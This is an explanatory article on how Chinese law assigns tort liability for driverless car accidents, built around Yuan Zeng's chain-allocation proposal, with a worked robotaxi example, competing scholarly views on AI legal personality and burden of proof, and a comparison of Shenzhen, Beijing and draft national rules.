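# Yuan Zeng's proposal for dividing liability for driverless car accidents along a chain

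## Who pays for a car accident under Chinese law

Yuan Zeng (袁曾) is a Chinese legal scholar who works on civil, commercial and maritime law and on the legal status of artificial intelligence. Around 2019 he published an article in *Oriental Law* (东方法学), a Shanghai law journal, on who should compensate people injured by driverless cars. Its title, 无人驾驶汽车侵权责任的链式分配机制——以算法应用为切入点, means roughly "A chain mechanism for allocating tort liability for driverless cars, with the use of algorithms as the starting point". Yuan proposed dividing tort liability, the duty to compensate someone for a wrongful harm that is not a breach of contract, along a chain of parties. At about that time he was a postdoctoral researcher at Shanghai Jiao Tong University's KoGuan Law School and a part-time researcher at Sun Yat-sen University, according to the author's note in his 2020 companion article on whether the law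 should treat AI systems as persons, *基于功能性视角的人工智能法律人格再审视*. By 2024 Shanghai University Law School listed him as an associate researcher.

Understanding Yuan Zeng's proposal requires knowing the ordinary rules for car accidents. In 2019 these came from three statutes: the Tort Liability Law, the Road Traffic Safety Law and the Product Quality Law. The Civil Code replaced the Tort Liability Law on 1 January 2021 but kept the substance of the provisions that matter here, which are cited below by their new article numbers. None of these statutes has a special rule for driverless cars. *Liability for Autonomous Vehicle Torts* (2025) found that China still had no national liability legislation for automated driving in December 2025, though several cities had made rules.

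So a crash victim can seek compensation from the people responsible for the vehicle, under traffic law, or from the companies that made and sold it, under product liability law.

### The traffic accident route

Every motor vehicle in China must carry third-party insurance, and under Article 76 of the Road Traffic Safety Law the insurer pays first, up to a ceiling. In September 2020 the insurance regulator set the ceilings at 180,000 yuan for death or disability, 18,000 for medical costs and 2,000 for property damage. If the insured side bears no responsibility for the accident, the ceilings fall to 18,000, 1,800 and 100 yuan.

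The parties themselves have to cover whatever the insurance leaves unpaid. When two motor vehicles collide, each side pays in proportion to its fault. When a motor vehicle hits a pedestrian or a cyclist, Article 76 is kinder to the weaker party:

- If the pedestrian was not at fault, the vehicle's side pays.
- If there is evidence that the pedestrian was at fault, the vehicle's side pays less, according to the degree of that fault.
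- If the vehicle's side was not at fault, it pays at most 10 percent.
- If the pedestrian collided with the vehicle on purpose, the vehicle's side pays nothing.

In practice the traffic police settle much of this. Shen Jianbo's (沈建波, 2024) Japanese-language study of Chinese accident law, *中国における自動運転車による交通事故責任についての考察（1）*, describes how they examine camera footage, the car's data recorder and the scene. They then issue a certificate that gives a party full, main, equal or secondary responsibility, meaning 100, 70, 50 or 30 percent of the damages. Judges generally adopt the certificate but can depart from it. In one Guangxi case, the police had split responsibility equally between a motorcyclist who failed to slow down and a student who crossed the road away from a crossing. The court held the motorcyclist mainly responsible, reasoning that the stronger party owes more care.

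Lawyers disagree about whether this liability is strict, meaning that it does not depend on proof of fault. According to Shen, the prevailing view is that it is, since the vehicle's side can owe up to 10 percent even when it did nothing wrong. A minority of scholars and some courts think Article 76 only presumes fault, so the vehicle's side can avoid paying most of the damages by proving it was not at fault. Quite a lot of money may depend on the answer when a car has no driver, though the dispute can seem to be only about terminology when a person is driving.

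Article 76 also does not define "the vehicle's side". Scholars take it to be whoever controls the vehicle's operation and benefits from it. When the owner is not the driver, the Civil Code holds the driver, whom it calls the "user", mainly liable, and the owner pays only for their own fault. Shen gives the example of a man who went to work in Guangdong and left his car and its keys at home. His brother took the car and killed a rider. The court made the owner pay 30 percent of what the insurance did not cover, because he had been careless with the car.

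### The product liability route

Under Article 1202 of the Civil Code, a producer must pay for harm that a defect in its product causes. The victim has to prove the defect, the harm and the causal link between them, but not that the producer was careless.

Article 1203 lets the victim claim from either the producer or the seller. A seller who has paid can recover the money from the producer if the producer caused the defect, and a producer who has paid can recover it from a seller whose fault caused the defect. This right is called recourse. A car's owner who has compensated a crash victim also has recourse against the producer if a defect caused the crash.

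Article 46 of the Product Quality Law defines a defect as an unreasonable danger to people or to other people's property. Where a national or industry safety standard exists, failing to meet it also counts as a defect, but meeting it does not free the producer from liability. In a Henan case that Shen reports, a firework shot sideways and destroyed a spectator's eye. The producer showed inspection reports from two cities that found its fireworks met the standard. It still lost, because a firework can meet the standard and be unreasonably dangerous.

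Under Article 41 of the same law, the producer is not liable if it can prove one of three defences: that it never put the product into circulation, that the defect did not yet exist when the product entered circulation, or that the science and technology of that time could not have revealed the defect. The third, known as the undiscoverable-defect defence, matters most when the product is software that learned to drive.

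Both routes can apply to the same accident. In a 2018 case from Zhejiang, a man on a new electric bicycle ran into a pedestrian, and the police held him fully responsible. But the bicycle was fast and heavy enough to count legally as a motorcycle, although its manual described it as a non-motor vehicle. The court found defects in both the design and the warnings, and made the rider pay 80 percent and the producer 20 percent. So Chinese courts were already dividing liability between a vehicle's user and its producer, without any theory about algorithms.

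### What changes when software drives

Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Up to Level 2, a human drives and the system only assists. A Level 3 system drives the car in limited conditions but may prompt the human to take over. A Level 4 system is also limited to set conditions but does not rely on a human to step in, and a Level 5 system can drive everywhere. China's 2021 national standard closely follows the American scale that most countries use.

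A court can still call someone the driver of a Level 3 car, but a Level 4 car may have nobody who fits that description. Wei Chao (魏超), in *自动驾驶汽车交通肇事的刑法归责*, describes fully driverless ride services already operating at Level 4 in Wuhan, Chongqing, Beijing and Shenzhen.

On the prevailing strict view, an injured pedestrian can still use the traffic accident route when the car has no driver, because the vehicle's side pays whenever its vehicle hits someone. A taxi company that controls the fleet and collects the fares is a natural candidate for "the vehicle's side". Liability for collisions between two motor vehicles, however, still depends entirely on fault, and it is unclear whose conduct the police should assess when one of the vehicles had no driver. It is also unclear whether the 10 percent cap applies when neither the vehicle's side nor the pedestrian did anything wrong. Article 76 has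 one clause for a pedestrian who is not at fault and another for a vehicle's side that is not at fault, and does not specify which prevails when both are true.

The better reading is probably that the cap doesn't apply. The clause on faultless pedestrians has no exception for careful drivers, and the cap comes directly after the clause that reduces liability for the pedestrian's fault, which suggests that the cap is the most extreme case of that reduction. But the cap's wording doesn't limit it to cases where the pedestrian was at fault, as a taxi company's lawyer would point out.

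Traffic law also raises a fairness problem, because it would make the operator pay for a problem it could not have fixed. *Comparing Tort Liability Frameworks in Autonomous Vehicle Accident Governance* (2026) observes that operators typically look after the vehicles day to day but do not control the core algorithms or the updates.

Product liability targets the car's maker, but its requirement of a defect is hard to apply to driving software that has learned from examples. A cracked brake disc departs from its design, and an engineer can show it to the court. Every car in a fleet, however, runs the same program, which may have worked exactly as its makers built it when the crash happened. The victim therefore has to show that the design itself is defective, and Ning Jincheng and Li Ruisheng (宁金成, 李瑞升, 2020) argue in *人工智能致损对传统《侵权责任法》的挑战及立法回应* that design defects in AI products are very hard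 to establish.

In a flagrant case, a court might infer the defect from the crash alone, much as the Henan court did with the firework. Chinese courts tend to ask what danger a consumer would expect, and nobody expects a taxi to drive into a person in plain view. But a firework should never fly sideways, whereas even an excellent driver will sometimes hit someone, so one collision does not show that the software drives unreasonably badly.

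*Comparing Tort Liability Frameworks in Autonomous Vehicle Accident Governance* reports that most Chinese product liability claims over assisted driving have so far failed, largely because drivers could not get the technical evidence. Even when courts order disclosure, defendants often withhold data, citing security or confidentiality. In these cases a human was supposed to be watching the road, so a passenger or pedestrian injured by a Level 4 car would start from a stronger position, but the company would still hold the data.

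Even if the victim proves a defect, the company can still argue that the defect was undiscoverable. A company that trains driving software knows that the software will fail in some situations, but not which ones. The defence fails every time if the court asks whether anyone could have discovered that the system makes mistakes, but it might often succeed if the court asks about the specific mistake, on this kind of street in this kind of light. Article 41 does not settle how narrowly to describe the defect. It also applies the test at the moment the product entered circulation, which suits a product that stays the same after sale, such as a firework, better than a car whose software changes every few weeks.

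Wang Liming (王利明, 2018), a professor at Renmin University, had run into the same difficulty a year earlier in *人工智能时代对民法学的新挑战*, published in Yuan's own journal. He accepted that a victim should be able to claim from the driver when a driverless car breaks down mechanically. When the operating program is at fault, he thought it might be unfair and too harsh to make the driver bear all the liability. He thought that whoever wrote the program should answer for it, and that the maker of the machine was not automatically the right party to hold liable. But several parties may have written the program together, and the victim may be unable to identify them. Wang wrote that how to divide the liability needed further discussion, and Yuan's chain is one way to divide it.

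### A driverless taxi, worked through

Take an invented case. A Level 4 taxi with nobody at the wheel hits a pedestrian who is crossing lawfully. The loss is 1,000,000 yuan: 200,000 in medical costs and 800,000 for disability and lost income. Three separate companies are involved. A software firm wrote the driving system, a carmaker installed it and sold the finished car, and a taxi operator owns the car and runs the service. The brakes and sensors worked. The software misjudged the pedestrian's path and braked too late. The operator had maintained the car properly and carries only the compulsory insurance. (A real operator would buy more, and that insurer would pay next.)

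A real accident can involve this many companies. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the ride-hailing company, the technology supplier and the carmaker all faced claims, according to *Comparing Tort Liability Frameworks in Autonomous Vehicle Accident Governance*. The victim's family settled, so the case produced no legal rule, as Wang noted at the time.

On the 2020 ceilings, the compulsory insurer pays 18,000 yuan towards the medical costs and 180,000 for the disability, 198,000 in all. That leaves 802,000. The pedestrian was not at fault, so the operator, as the vehicle's side, pays the whole of it. (When Yuan wrote, the two ceilings came to 120,000, and the operator would have owed 880,000.)

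Suppose instead that the operator persuades the court that nobody on its side was at fault and that the cap applies. The lower insurance ceilings would presumably apply too, so the insurer would pay 19,800 yuan. The operator would owe at most 10 percent of the remaining 980,200, which is 98,020. The pedestrian would collect 117,820 yuan and would have to seek the other 882,180 through product liability. The operator's bill for the same crash and injuries differs by a factor of eight between the two cases.

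The pedestrian could also claim against the carmaker from the start, alone or together with the operator, but would have to prove that the software was defective. Hardly anyone would do this if the operator can pay.

On the usual reading, an operator that has paid 802,000 yuan can seek recourse from the carmaker, but it must now prove the defect. If it succeeds and the carmaker cannot show that the defect was undiscoverable, the carmaker bears the 802,000 yuan. The carmaker can then seek recourse from the software firm, most likely under their supply contract. The insurer probably bears its own loss, since its right of recourse is meant for cases like drunk or unlicensed driving.

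The software firm comes last in this sequence, although its program made the fatal decision. The pedestrian could try suing it directly, but Articles 1202 and 1203 mention only producers and sellers, and it is uncertain whether a company that supplies code is a "producer" of the car. Ning and Li want the legislature to add designers to the list. If the carmaker proves that the defect was undiscoverable, the claims stop there, and the operator has to pay 802,000 yuan for a mistake in software that it neither wrote nor could change.

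## How Yuan Zeng divides liability along the chain

Yuan's chain links the parties who design, make, run and use a driverless car. Neither the text of the 2019 article nor an abstract or description of it could be found, and its exact title is unconfirmed. It is therefore unclear who pays the victim first under the scheme, whose liability depends on fault, and what recourse or insurance Yuan had in mind.

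Starting with the use of algorithms is at least understandable, since the software firm is the last to be held liable under existing law. This may not have been Yuan's own complaint about existing law.

### Looking behind the AI system

Yuan's 2020 article on legal personality, which he submitted in October 2018, dates from the same period and is more informative about where he thinks liability should end up. A legal person is anything that can hold rights and duties in its own name, such as a human or a company. Some Chinese scholars would give AI systems this status and others would refuse it. Yuan thinks that neither granting it fully nor refusing it outright meets practical needs, and he defends limited legal personality as a compromise.

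The argument for giving AI systems legal personality is historical. The law has extended personality to new holders and invented artificial persons. Yuan concludes that legal personality is a functional arrangement that the law grants to solve a practical problem. This argument doesn't require AI systems to be conscious or resemble humans, just as companies don't have to be conscious or resemble humans to be legal persons.

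Yuan's principle of "piercing the AI veil" (穿透人工智能面纱) is to look behind the AI system to the people responsible for it. This addresses the worry that businesses would use the new legal person to avoid liability. If a taxi were a legal person with no money, for example, its operator could otherwise send an injured pedestrian to the taxi for compensation.

The phrase echoes company law. A company's shareholders normally don't owe its debts, but Chinese law makes them jointly liable if they abuse the company's separate status to evade debts and seriously harm its creditors. In company law, then, piercing the veil is the exception. Yuan makes it the first principle for attributing liability. (The article's English abstract loses this: it has a doctrine that can "unveil the mysteries of AI liability".)

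This makes it doubtful how much legal personality adds. If a court always starts by looking behind the AI system, calling the system a person changes little in an accident case. Personality may matter more elsewhere, since Yuan is also concerned with the ownership of intellectual property and lists smart contracts among the article's keywords. A *first* principle could also leave room for a second, under which the AI system pays something itself, but the abstract doesn't mention one.

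If Yuan applied the same principle to vehicles, the car itself probably bears no liability, or at least isn't the first to pay. His proposal would then differ from *自动驾驶汽车侵权责任问题研究* (2019), which proposes making the self-driving car a legal person that, in private use, pays from its own assets once the insurance runs out.

### What this means for the taxi

In the taxi example, piercing the AI veil would stop the operator, the carmaker and the software firm from avoiding liability by blaming the car. But the principle doesn't determine which of the three is liable, or whether the carmaker can still argue that the defect was undiscoverable.

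The chain determines which companies are liable. Without its rules on shares and order of payment, any figure for the software firm's liability would be a guess.

The "people" behind an AI system are often companies, which are legal persons too. Piercing the AI veil gets the victim only as far as the company, so if a software firm has no money, the victim would need ordinary company law to reach its shareholders.

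In 2020, Yuan called for a systematic adjustment of the legal system. This is too general for a legislature to work out whether to add software designers to the product liability articles, or whether to rewrite the undiscoverable-defect defence.

### Did Yuan change his mind about algorithms?

Yuan's 2024 article on governing generative AI, *生成式人工智能治理的法律回应*, can seem to retreat from his 2019 starting point. He argues that current governance focuses too much on regulating algorithms and neglects the overall duties of the responsible parties. As a result, he says, legal theory can't keep up with the technology and offers little help with practical problems. He wants a complete framework, and he wants legal research to take place earlier.

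The 2024 article probably does not retract the chain proposal. Regulating algorithms means telling companies in advance how their systems may work, whereas the chain divides the cost of an accident after it happens. Someone can think regulators focus too much on algorithms and still think a court should begin by asking how an algorithm was used and by whom. The article's abstract also mentions neither driverless cars nor the chain.

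The complaint fits well with piercing the AI veil, since both shift attention from the system to whoever is responsible for it. Yuan has become blunter about who that is, and now writes that private technology capital is becoming the real holder of power in the digital space.

Yuan's view on personality may have changed more. In 2024 he describes generative AI as a tool of production that has acquired humanlike abilities to reason and act, and the abstract doesn't mention limited personality. This description is consistent with his functional view, under which the law could give personality to a tool if doing so were useful, though "tool" is an odd word for something one wants the law to treat as a person.

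## Where other Chinese scholars disagree

No one seems to have published criticism of Yuan's chain article. The proposals below compete with the chain but were not written in response to it.

Feng Jie (冯洁, 2019), a legal theorist at Tianjin University of Commerce, directly opposed Yuan's view on legal personality. Yuan had published an article on limited personality, *人工智能有限法律人格审视*, in *Oriental Law* in 2017. Two years later, in the same journal, Feng Jie's *人工智能体法律主体地位的法理反思* cited it as the example of the view that AI systems should be legal persons, and argued that they neither can nor should be. Yuan submitted his 2020 article before Feng Jie's came out, although its title calls it a "re-examination" of the subject, which makes it look like a reply.

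### Can the car itself be liable?

Zhang and Xiao (2019) think the car itself can be liable. In *自动驾驶汽车侵权责任问题研究*, they propose that when a privately used driverless car hits someone, the insurer pays first. The police then treat the car as the driver and decide its responsibility under the ordinary accident rules, and the car pays the rest from its own assets. The car can then seek reimbursement from the designer, maker, seller or user. For public transport, the self-driving transport industry would pay jointly through a fund, though individual companies could still be liable.

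This would give the police a driver to assess when a Level 4 car hits another car. They could ask whether the Level 4 car ran a red light or braked late, as they would with a person. The victim would not have to prove that the software was defective. In the taxi example, the industry fund would pay the pedestrian the 802,000 yuan that insurance did not cover, and the companies could argue about the software later.

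But if a car has a right of recourse, somebody has to sue on its behalf. That would probably be the owner, who in private use is often also the "user" whom the car might need to sue.

Xu Zhongyuan (许中缘, 2019) of Central South University proposes a "tool-like personality" for cars in *论智能汽车侵权责任立法*. The maker, the developer and the driver would pay into a fund for the car, which would serve as the car's assets when it owed damages. This description follows a Japanese summary by Feng Jue, a critic, which calls the fund "venture capital", presumably a mistranslation of something like "risk fund". Xu prefers the term "smart car" to "driverless car" because such cars still needed a driver at the time, which may be why the driver contributes. In a Level 4 taxi, the operator would presumably have to contribute instead.

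Legal personality for AI looks most attractive in a case described by the American lawyer John Frank Weaver (2019), whose *人工智能机器人的法律责任* Zheng Zhifeng translated into Chinese. In this case, whoever supervised the AI system was careful, nobody else caused the accident, and the product had no defect. Weaver thinks it is then most accurate to say that the AI system caused the harm, and that it should pay from insurance or a reserve.

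Feng Jue (冯珏, 2020) answered Xu in a paper for a Chinese-Japanese symposium, *自動走行車による事故の責任分担時の財産基礎*. Its main objection is that the scheme wastes money. People form companies to pool their money, whereas giving each car its own assets splits pooled money up. Suppose, for example, that an operator with 1,000 taxis sets aside 100,000 yuan for each. The total is 100 million yuan, but a pedestrian injured by one taxi can reach only 100,000 of it. The other 99.9 million sits unused, assigned to cars that haven't hit anyone. Insurance instead collects a little from every car and pays out where an accident happens.

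Feng Jue also denies that owning assets would make the car a person. Some scholars see a model for driverless cars in Roman law, which let the head of a family give a son or a slave property to trade with and limited his own liability for their debts to that property. But sons and slaves could manage property because they were humans who could reason, and they used it to do business, while a car's fund would mostly sit unused until an accident. Feng Jue concedes that a robotaxi earns fares, but running each taxi as a separate business would cost more than running the fleet as one.

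Feng Jue also objects to compensation funds, which matters for Zhang and Xiao's plan for public transport. The United States pays for vaccine injuries out of a tax that starts at 75 cents a dose. That works because serious reactions are rare and fairly evenly spread, so the fund can predict its costs. Driving software could fail across a whole area at once, for example after a cyberattack, so a fund would hold too much money most of the time and too little in a disaster. Replacing liability with a fund would also remove the pressure on companies to make an immature technology safer.

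The argument about mass failures seems weak, because it counts against insurance too. Feng Jue recommends insurance, arguing that accident risk becomes nearly constant with enough data. If that is true, an industry fund could also predict its costs. Otherwise, mass failures would be a problem for insurers too. The argument about safety is stronger, though Zhang and Xiao partly answer it by leaving individual companies open to liability.

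Feng Jie's objection is more fundamental than cost. Feng Jie argues that a legal person must be able to understand rights and duties and adjust its conduct to them, and that the law must also have a good reason to grant it that status. A company qualifies because human officers act for it and the law attributes their acts to the company. A robot is more like a chimpanzee, which can learn that taking another animal's banana leads to a beating but not that taking it is wrong. Feng Jie also rejects a halfway status, because legal persons can have many rights or few, but an entity must first qualify as a legal person to have any.

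Yuan could reject this starting point, since he treats personality as a functional arrangement that doesn't require a mind. He would find it harder to answer Feng Jie's other claim, that personality would have no function here. The owner, maker or user could pay the victim or set up a fund, or the law could require insurance. None of these options requires the robot to be a person, just as compulsory car insurance doesn't require the car to be one. This also answers Weaver's argument, because insurance can pay the victim when nobody is at fault.

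Feng Jie adds the example of a pet owner who sets aside a small sum as the pet's property and refuses to pay a bitten passer-by more than that. Yuan's principle of piercing the AI veil would prevent the AI equivalent, but only by disregarding the legal personality that made it possible.

Shi Guanbin (石冠彬, 2019), in *人工智能民事主体资格论*, sees no obstacle in legal theory to giving AI systems legal personality, and would treat compulsory insurance money as the AI system's equivalent of a company's registered capital. But Shi thinks the change is not urgent as long as existing law is adequate.

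Zhang, Tie and Zhou (2025) base their scheme on compulsory insurance on the producer's side, without giving driving systems legal personality. Insurance is a more useful subject for debate than personality, which matters little to an injured pedestrian. If the producer has to buy the insurance, the cost of bad software falls on a company that can improve it.

### Should the software firm answer directly to the victim?

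Ning and Li also reject legal personality for AI systems, partly because making a car pay would not make it more careful, since it can't recall or repair itself. They treat AI as a product and would amend product liability law to fit it.

Their main amendment makes the designer strictly liable alongside the producer. The victim could claim from the designer, the producer or the seller, and whoever paid could then recover the money from the party finally responsible, either the designer if the program was defective or a hacker who had attacked the system. A user who misused the system would also be liable, but not under product liability law.

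Ning and Li point out that designers and producers are often separate companies, partly to isolate risk, and that the producer can't control what a learning system decides after sale. Some scholars object that a system might break out of its original algorithm, and that nobody who made it should then be held responsible for the result. Ning and Li reply with the example of a car that learns to drift and causes an accident by drifting into a parking space. The designer decides what the system may learn, so in their view a car that can teach itself to drift has a gap in its design.

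Ning and Li are just as strict about the undiscoverable-defect defence. They would let designers use it, but a designer would be liable for any risk that current technology could identify in advance, whether or not anyone could prevent it. One such risk is that a learning system will make decisions nobody foresaw, so the software firm in the taxi example could not escape liability by describing the defect narrowly. Ning and Li say that keeping the defence protects innovation, but their interpretation leaves very little of it.

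There is a reasonable case for having the carmaker, rather than the victim, pursue the designer. The carmaker chose the software, put it in the car, and could have demanded a contract under which the designer reimburses it. The victim can also identify the carmaker from the name on the bonnet, which avoids Wang Liming's problem of finding out who wrote the program. A small software firm that supplies several carmakers might also struggle to defend lawsuits from accident victims all over the country. Huang Jingxuan (黄婧璇, 2024), in *无人驾驶汽车交通事故侵权责任主体认定研究*, keeps to the familiar defendants, arguing that producers and sellers should be liable instead of users at high levels of automation.

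Most of this doesn't count against Ning and Li's proposal, which allows the victim to sue the designer but doesn't require it. A pedestrian who can't identify the software firm can sue the carmaker as before. The software firm ends up paying for its own defects through recourse anyway, so a direct claim mostly changes whether the money passes through the carmaker first. Luo Yuzhong and Mei Qijun (罗煜中, 梅其君, 2026), philosophers at Guizhou University, take a compatible view in *自动驾驶无需高阶道德算法吗？*. They accept that automation settles responsibility before any accident happens, but deny that this burdens algorithm suppliers with "original sin".

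Direct liability matters most when the carmaker can't pay. If the 10 percent cap applies in the taxi example and the carmaker has gone bankrupt, the pedestrian may be able to sue only the seller for most of the loss under existing law. Ning and Li would let the pedestrian sue the software firm too. Direct liability also matters when the supply contract limits what the software firm owes the carmaker, because that limit would not normally bind the pedestrian. The disagreement doesn't arise when the carmaker writes its own software, because the designer and producer are then the same company.

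### Who has to prove what the software did?

An extra defendant does little to help a victim who can't prove a defect. If nobody can explain the software's decision, whoever bears the burden of proof loses. Zhai and Ding (2025), in *Who Takes Responsibility When Self-Driving Cars Crash?*, describe a fatal crash after which everyone involved tried to determine who was responsible. The companies may not always know either. Zhao, Cui and Liu (赵薇, 崔傅成, 刘春涛, 2026), in an industry study, list the explainability of driving algorithms among the constraints on large-scale commercial use.

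Ning and Li would put the burden of proof on the designer, but only for design defects. The victim would first show from the car's outward behaviour that its design caused the harm. The designer would then have to prove that the design was not defective, or that the defect did not cause the harm. The ordinary rules would still apply to a substandard tyre or a missing instruction.

Ning and Li illustrate what counts as a defect with the 2018 Uber crash in Arizona. If the car detected the pedestrian but could not have avoided hitting her, it was not defective. If it failed to detect her, or detected her and reacted too late, it was unreasonably dangerous. The invented taxi, which braked too late, would probably fail this test. Ning and Li would also count a breach of ethical standards as a defect, so designers would have to consider, for instance, whether a car should cross a double yellow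 line to avoid a child.

Victims may struggle to benefit from the reversed burden of proof because they must first classify the defect. A taxi that brakes late because its software misread the scene looks the same to a bystander as one with a badly made brake. Only the software error is a design defect, and telling the two apart may take data that the victim doesn't have. The reversal would help most victims only if courts assumed that an unexplained failure to brake in time came from the design.

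Chen, Cai and Wei (2024), in *Distribution of the Burden of Proof in Autonomous Driving Tort Cases*, avoid this difficulty by requiring the producer to disprove any kind of defect. The victim would need only preliminary evidence that the defect more likely than not caused the harm, and the producer would have to rebut it to a higher standard. They considered merely lowering the standard of proof for victims, but thought producers could then use counter-evidence to make the court doubt the victim's case.

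Chinese law already has rules of this kind. Chen and colleagues cite patent law, under which a company accused of copying a manufacturing process may have to show that its own process is different. In food and drug cases, consumers need only preliminary evidence that the product harmed them. Their closest example seems to be consumer law, which requires a car's seller to disprove an alleged defect, but a pedestrian hasn't bought the car.

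Chen and colleagues present their proposal as a lesson from Germany, but by their own account German law doesn't go nearly as far. Under Germany's Product Liability Act, the victim still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. In ordinary negligence claims, German courts did shift the burden of proving fault to the producer, but Chinese product liability doesn't require fault anyway. The proposal may still be good, but German law isn't a precedent for its most important part.

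A milder option is to presume a defect when the producer fails to disclose relevant information about the system, as the European Commission proposed in 2022. Chen and colleagues think this does too little for victims. But *Comparing Tort Liability Frameworks in Autonomous Vehicle Accident Governance* found that defendants in China often withhold their data, so the presumption may suit China better than they think. A company could still defend itself if it disclosed its records, but if it withheld them it would have to disprove the defect.

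Chen and colleagues also want recorders like those German law requires, which log when control passes between the driver and the system and when the system fails. If a technical failure came immediately before the crash, a court could infer that it caused the crash. The recorders would be very useful for a Level 3 car, where the parties may dispute who was driving. They would help the pedestrian in the taxi example less, because the software was in control throughout and never broke down.

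Dividing liability among more companies could make the victim's task even harder if each company owes only its own share. Suppose a court splits the taxi operator's 802,000 yuan so that the software firm owes 60 percent, the carmaker 30 percent and the operator 10 percent. (These shares are invented.) The pedestrian then has to pursue all three, and each will blame the other two using data that the pedestrian can't check. If the software firm has no money, the pedestrian loses 481,200 yuan. But if each company owes the pedestrian the whole amount and they settle the shares among themselves, an extra defendant can only help. Ning and Li's proposal seems to work this way, and so does German law when several manufacturers are liable for the same product.

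Chen and colleagues suggest that China might also adopt the German rule for a vehicle's holder, who roughly corresponds to "the vehicle's side" in Chinese law. The holder is liable even without fault, except in cases of force majeure or when someone drives the vehicle without permission. A flaw in the driving software does not count as force majeure, so the taxi operator would have to pay the pedestrian in full and could not invoke the 10 percent cap. The operator, rather than the pedestrian, would then have to prove that the software was defective. It is much better placed to do so because it has records from its own fleet and can negotiate access to the rest before it buys the cars.

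## How Chinese rules for automated vehicles assign liability

Since Yuan's article appeared, Chinese cities have begun making rules on who pays when an automated car causes an accident, and a national law is on its way. Shenzhen's regulations came first and took effect on 1 August 2022. 深圳市司法局, the city's justice bureau, publishes an official English text, *Regulations of Shenzhen Special Economic Zone on the Administration of Intelligent Connected Vehicles* (2024). Beijing followed with *北京市自动驾驶汽车条例* (2024), which took effect on 1 April 2025.

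On 25 August 2026 the national legislature received a draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, *道路交通安全法（修订草案）* (2026), which includes a chapter on automated cars. The draft needs further readings and a majority vote to become law, as Caixin (2026) explains in *道交法修订草案新增专章规定*, and it was still under review at the end of October.

| | Shenzhen | Beijing | Draft national law |
|---|---|---|---|
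| Who pays what insurance doesn't cover | The driver, or the owner and manager if a fully automatic car has no driver | National law decides | "The vehicle's side", as now |
| Who can be pursued afterwards | The manufacturer or seller, if a defect caused the damage | National law decides | The producer or seller of a defective vehicle or part |
| Is the algorithm designer named as liable? | No | No | No |
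| Insurance | Compulsory and commercial third-party insurance, plus passenger insurance if the car carries people | For tests and pilots: compulsory, carrier's liability and supplementary commercial insurance | Compulsory insurance, with commercial insurance encouraged |
| Driving data | At least 90 seconds before an accident or failure, kept for at least 30 days | Companies upload operating data to a city platform; no fixed period | Makers supply data to the police; no fixed period |

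### Shenzhen's rule and the taxi

In Shenzhen, a human driver pays first even if the software was driving. Level 3 and Level 4 cars must have a driver who sits in the driver's seat, watches the road and is ready to take over at any time. Only a Level 5 car can operate without a driver, and only in areas that the traffic police designate.

So Shenzhen's liability rule doesn't cover the taxi in the running example, a Level 4 car with nobody at the wheel. The taxi could run there as a test or "demonstration" vehicle, but the regulations' chapter on accidents covers only registered cars and leaves demonstrations to other rules. The regulations do define the organiser of a demonstration as a party that "assumes corresponding responsibilities". *Liability for Autonomous Vehicle Torts* says the owner-pays rule covers Level 4 too, but the text of the regulations doesn't support this.

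Suppose the taxi is a registered Level 5 car. The compulsory insurer pays the pedestrian 198,000 yuan, which leaves 802,000. Shenzhen's regulations also require commercial third-party insurance, with no minimum cover, and that insurer pays next. If the policy limit is 500,000 yuan, the operator owes the remaining 302,000, but if the limit is 2 million, it owes nothing. The operator can then claim what it paid from the carmaker or the seller if it proves a defect, and the software firm still comes last.

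The result is nearly the same as under national law. Shenzhen's rule mostly confirms that "the vehicle's side" means the owner and manager when there is no driver. It applies only when responsibility lies with the vehicle's side, and it doesn't set how much that side owes, so the operator could still argue for the 10 percent cap.

If the taxi were instead a registered Level 4 car with a safety driver, the wording would make that driver liable for the software's mistake. In practice, the taxi company would pay, because Chinese employers are generally liable for harm their employees cause at work.

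The data rule only partly helps the pedestrian. The car must record its position, operating status and driving mode, along with video from inside and outside. These records would show that the taxi braked late, but they might not show why, since the list doesn't expressly include how the software classified the pedestrian or where it predicted the pedestrian would go. The 30 days is also short, because a badly injured pedestrian could spend all of it in hospital.

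### Beijing and the other cities

Beijing's regulations don't determine who pays for an accident. They refer accidents to the traffic police, who handle them under national rules. The drafters followed a principle of "limited legislation", according to their explanatory note, *关于《北京市自动驾驶汽车条例（征求意见稿）》的说明*. Kong Xiangwen, a law professor at the University of International Business and Economics, told Caijing (2026), in *自动驾驶出事，找谁赔？*, that cities had reached the limits of their powers on questions such as liability. Yu, Zhu and Zheng (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicles Regulation in Beijing*, argue that conditions were not yet right for a national law either.

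Beijing's rules mostly add requirements about evidence and money. A company that wants to run a road pilot must show that it can bear liability, and must employ safety officers and remote monitors. Its carrier's liability insurance covers passengers but not pedestrians.

After an accident, companies must give the police evidence and, on request, an analysis of what happened. They must also let owners look up the car's operating data and let users look up data on accidents during their own use. These rules don't give an injured pedestrian access, since the pedestrian is neither an owner nor a user. The taxi operator, as owner, could use the data to prove a defect when it seeks recourse from the carmaker.

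According to *Liability for Autonomous Vehicle Torts*, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Wuhan distinguish human from automated driving, as Shenzhen does, while Wuxi and Suzhou leave accidents to existing law, as Beijing does. Shanghai's list of potentially responsible parties includes system developers, and Guangzhou has a vague category of "responsible third party" that might cover technology suppliers. Being listed doesn't mean a party must compensate victims, however, and the study still faults local rules because they tend to leave out software developers and data providers.

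### National permits and the draft law

For now, the national government deals with Level 3 and Level 4 cars mainly through permits. In November 2023 four ministries announced a pilot, which Duan Zhichao and colleagues (2023) of the law firm Han Kun describe in *《关于开展智能网联汽车准入和上路通行试点工作的通知》解读*. The carmaker applies jointly with the company that will use the cars. The model needs product approval before going on the road, the cars may drive only in limited areas, and a safety officer must sit in the driver's seat. The company using the cars has duties concerning monitoring, data security and liability for accidents.

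The ministries had chosen nine such consortia by June 2024, according to Wei. The fully driverless taxis already running in several cities presumably depend on local permission, because the national pilot requires someone in the driver's seat.

The draft law would make a bigger change to who is responsible for traffic violations. If a car breaks a traffic rule while its automated system is driving, Article 97 would hold the manufacturer or importer responsible unless it proves that the system had nothing to do with the violation. Caijing points out that this applies to penalties, such as a fine for running a red light, and doesn't shift civil compensation, such as a victim's hospital bill, to carmakers.

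Article 91 covers compensation and keeps the substance of the present Article 76, including the uncertainty over the 10 percent cap. The legislature has not yet resolved that uncertainty, though it could easily do so while rewriting the law.

Article 97 might matter more when two motor vehicles collide, because liability then depends on fault. The police could assess a violation by the automated system even if the car had no driver. But the draft doesn't specify whether a violation that the carmaker is responsible for also counts as the operator's fault.

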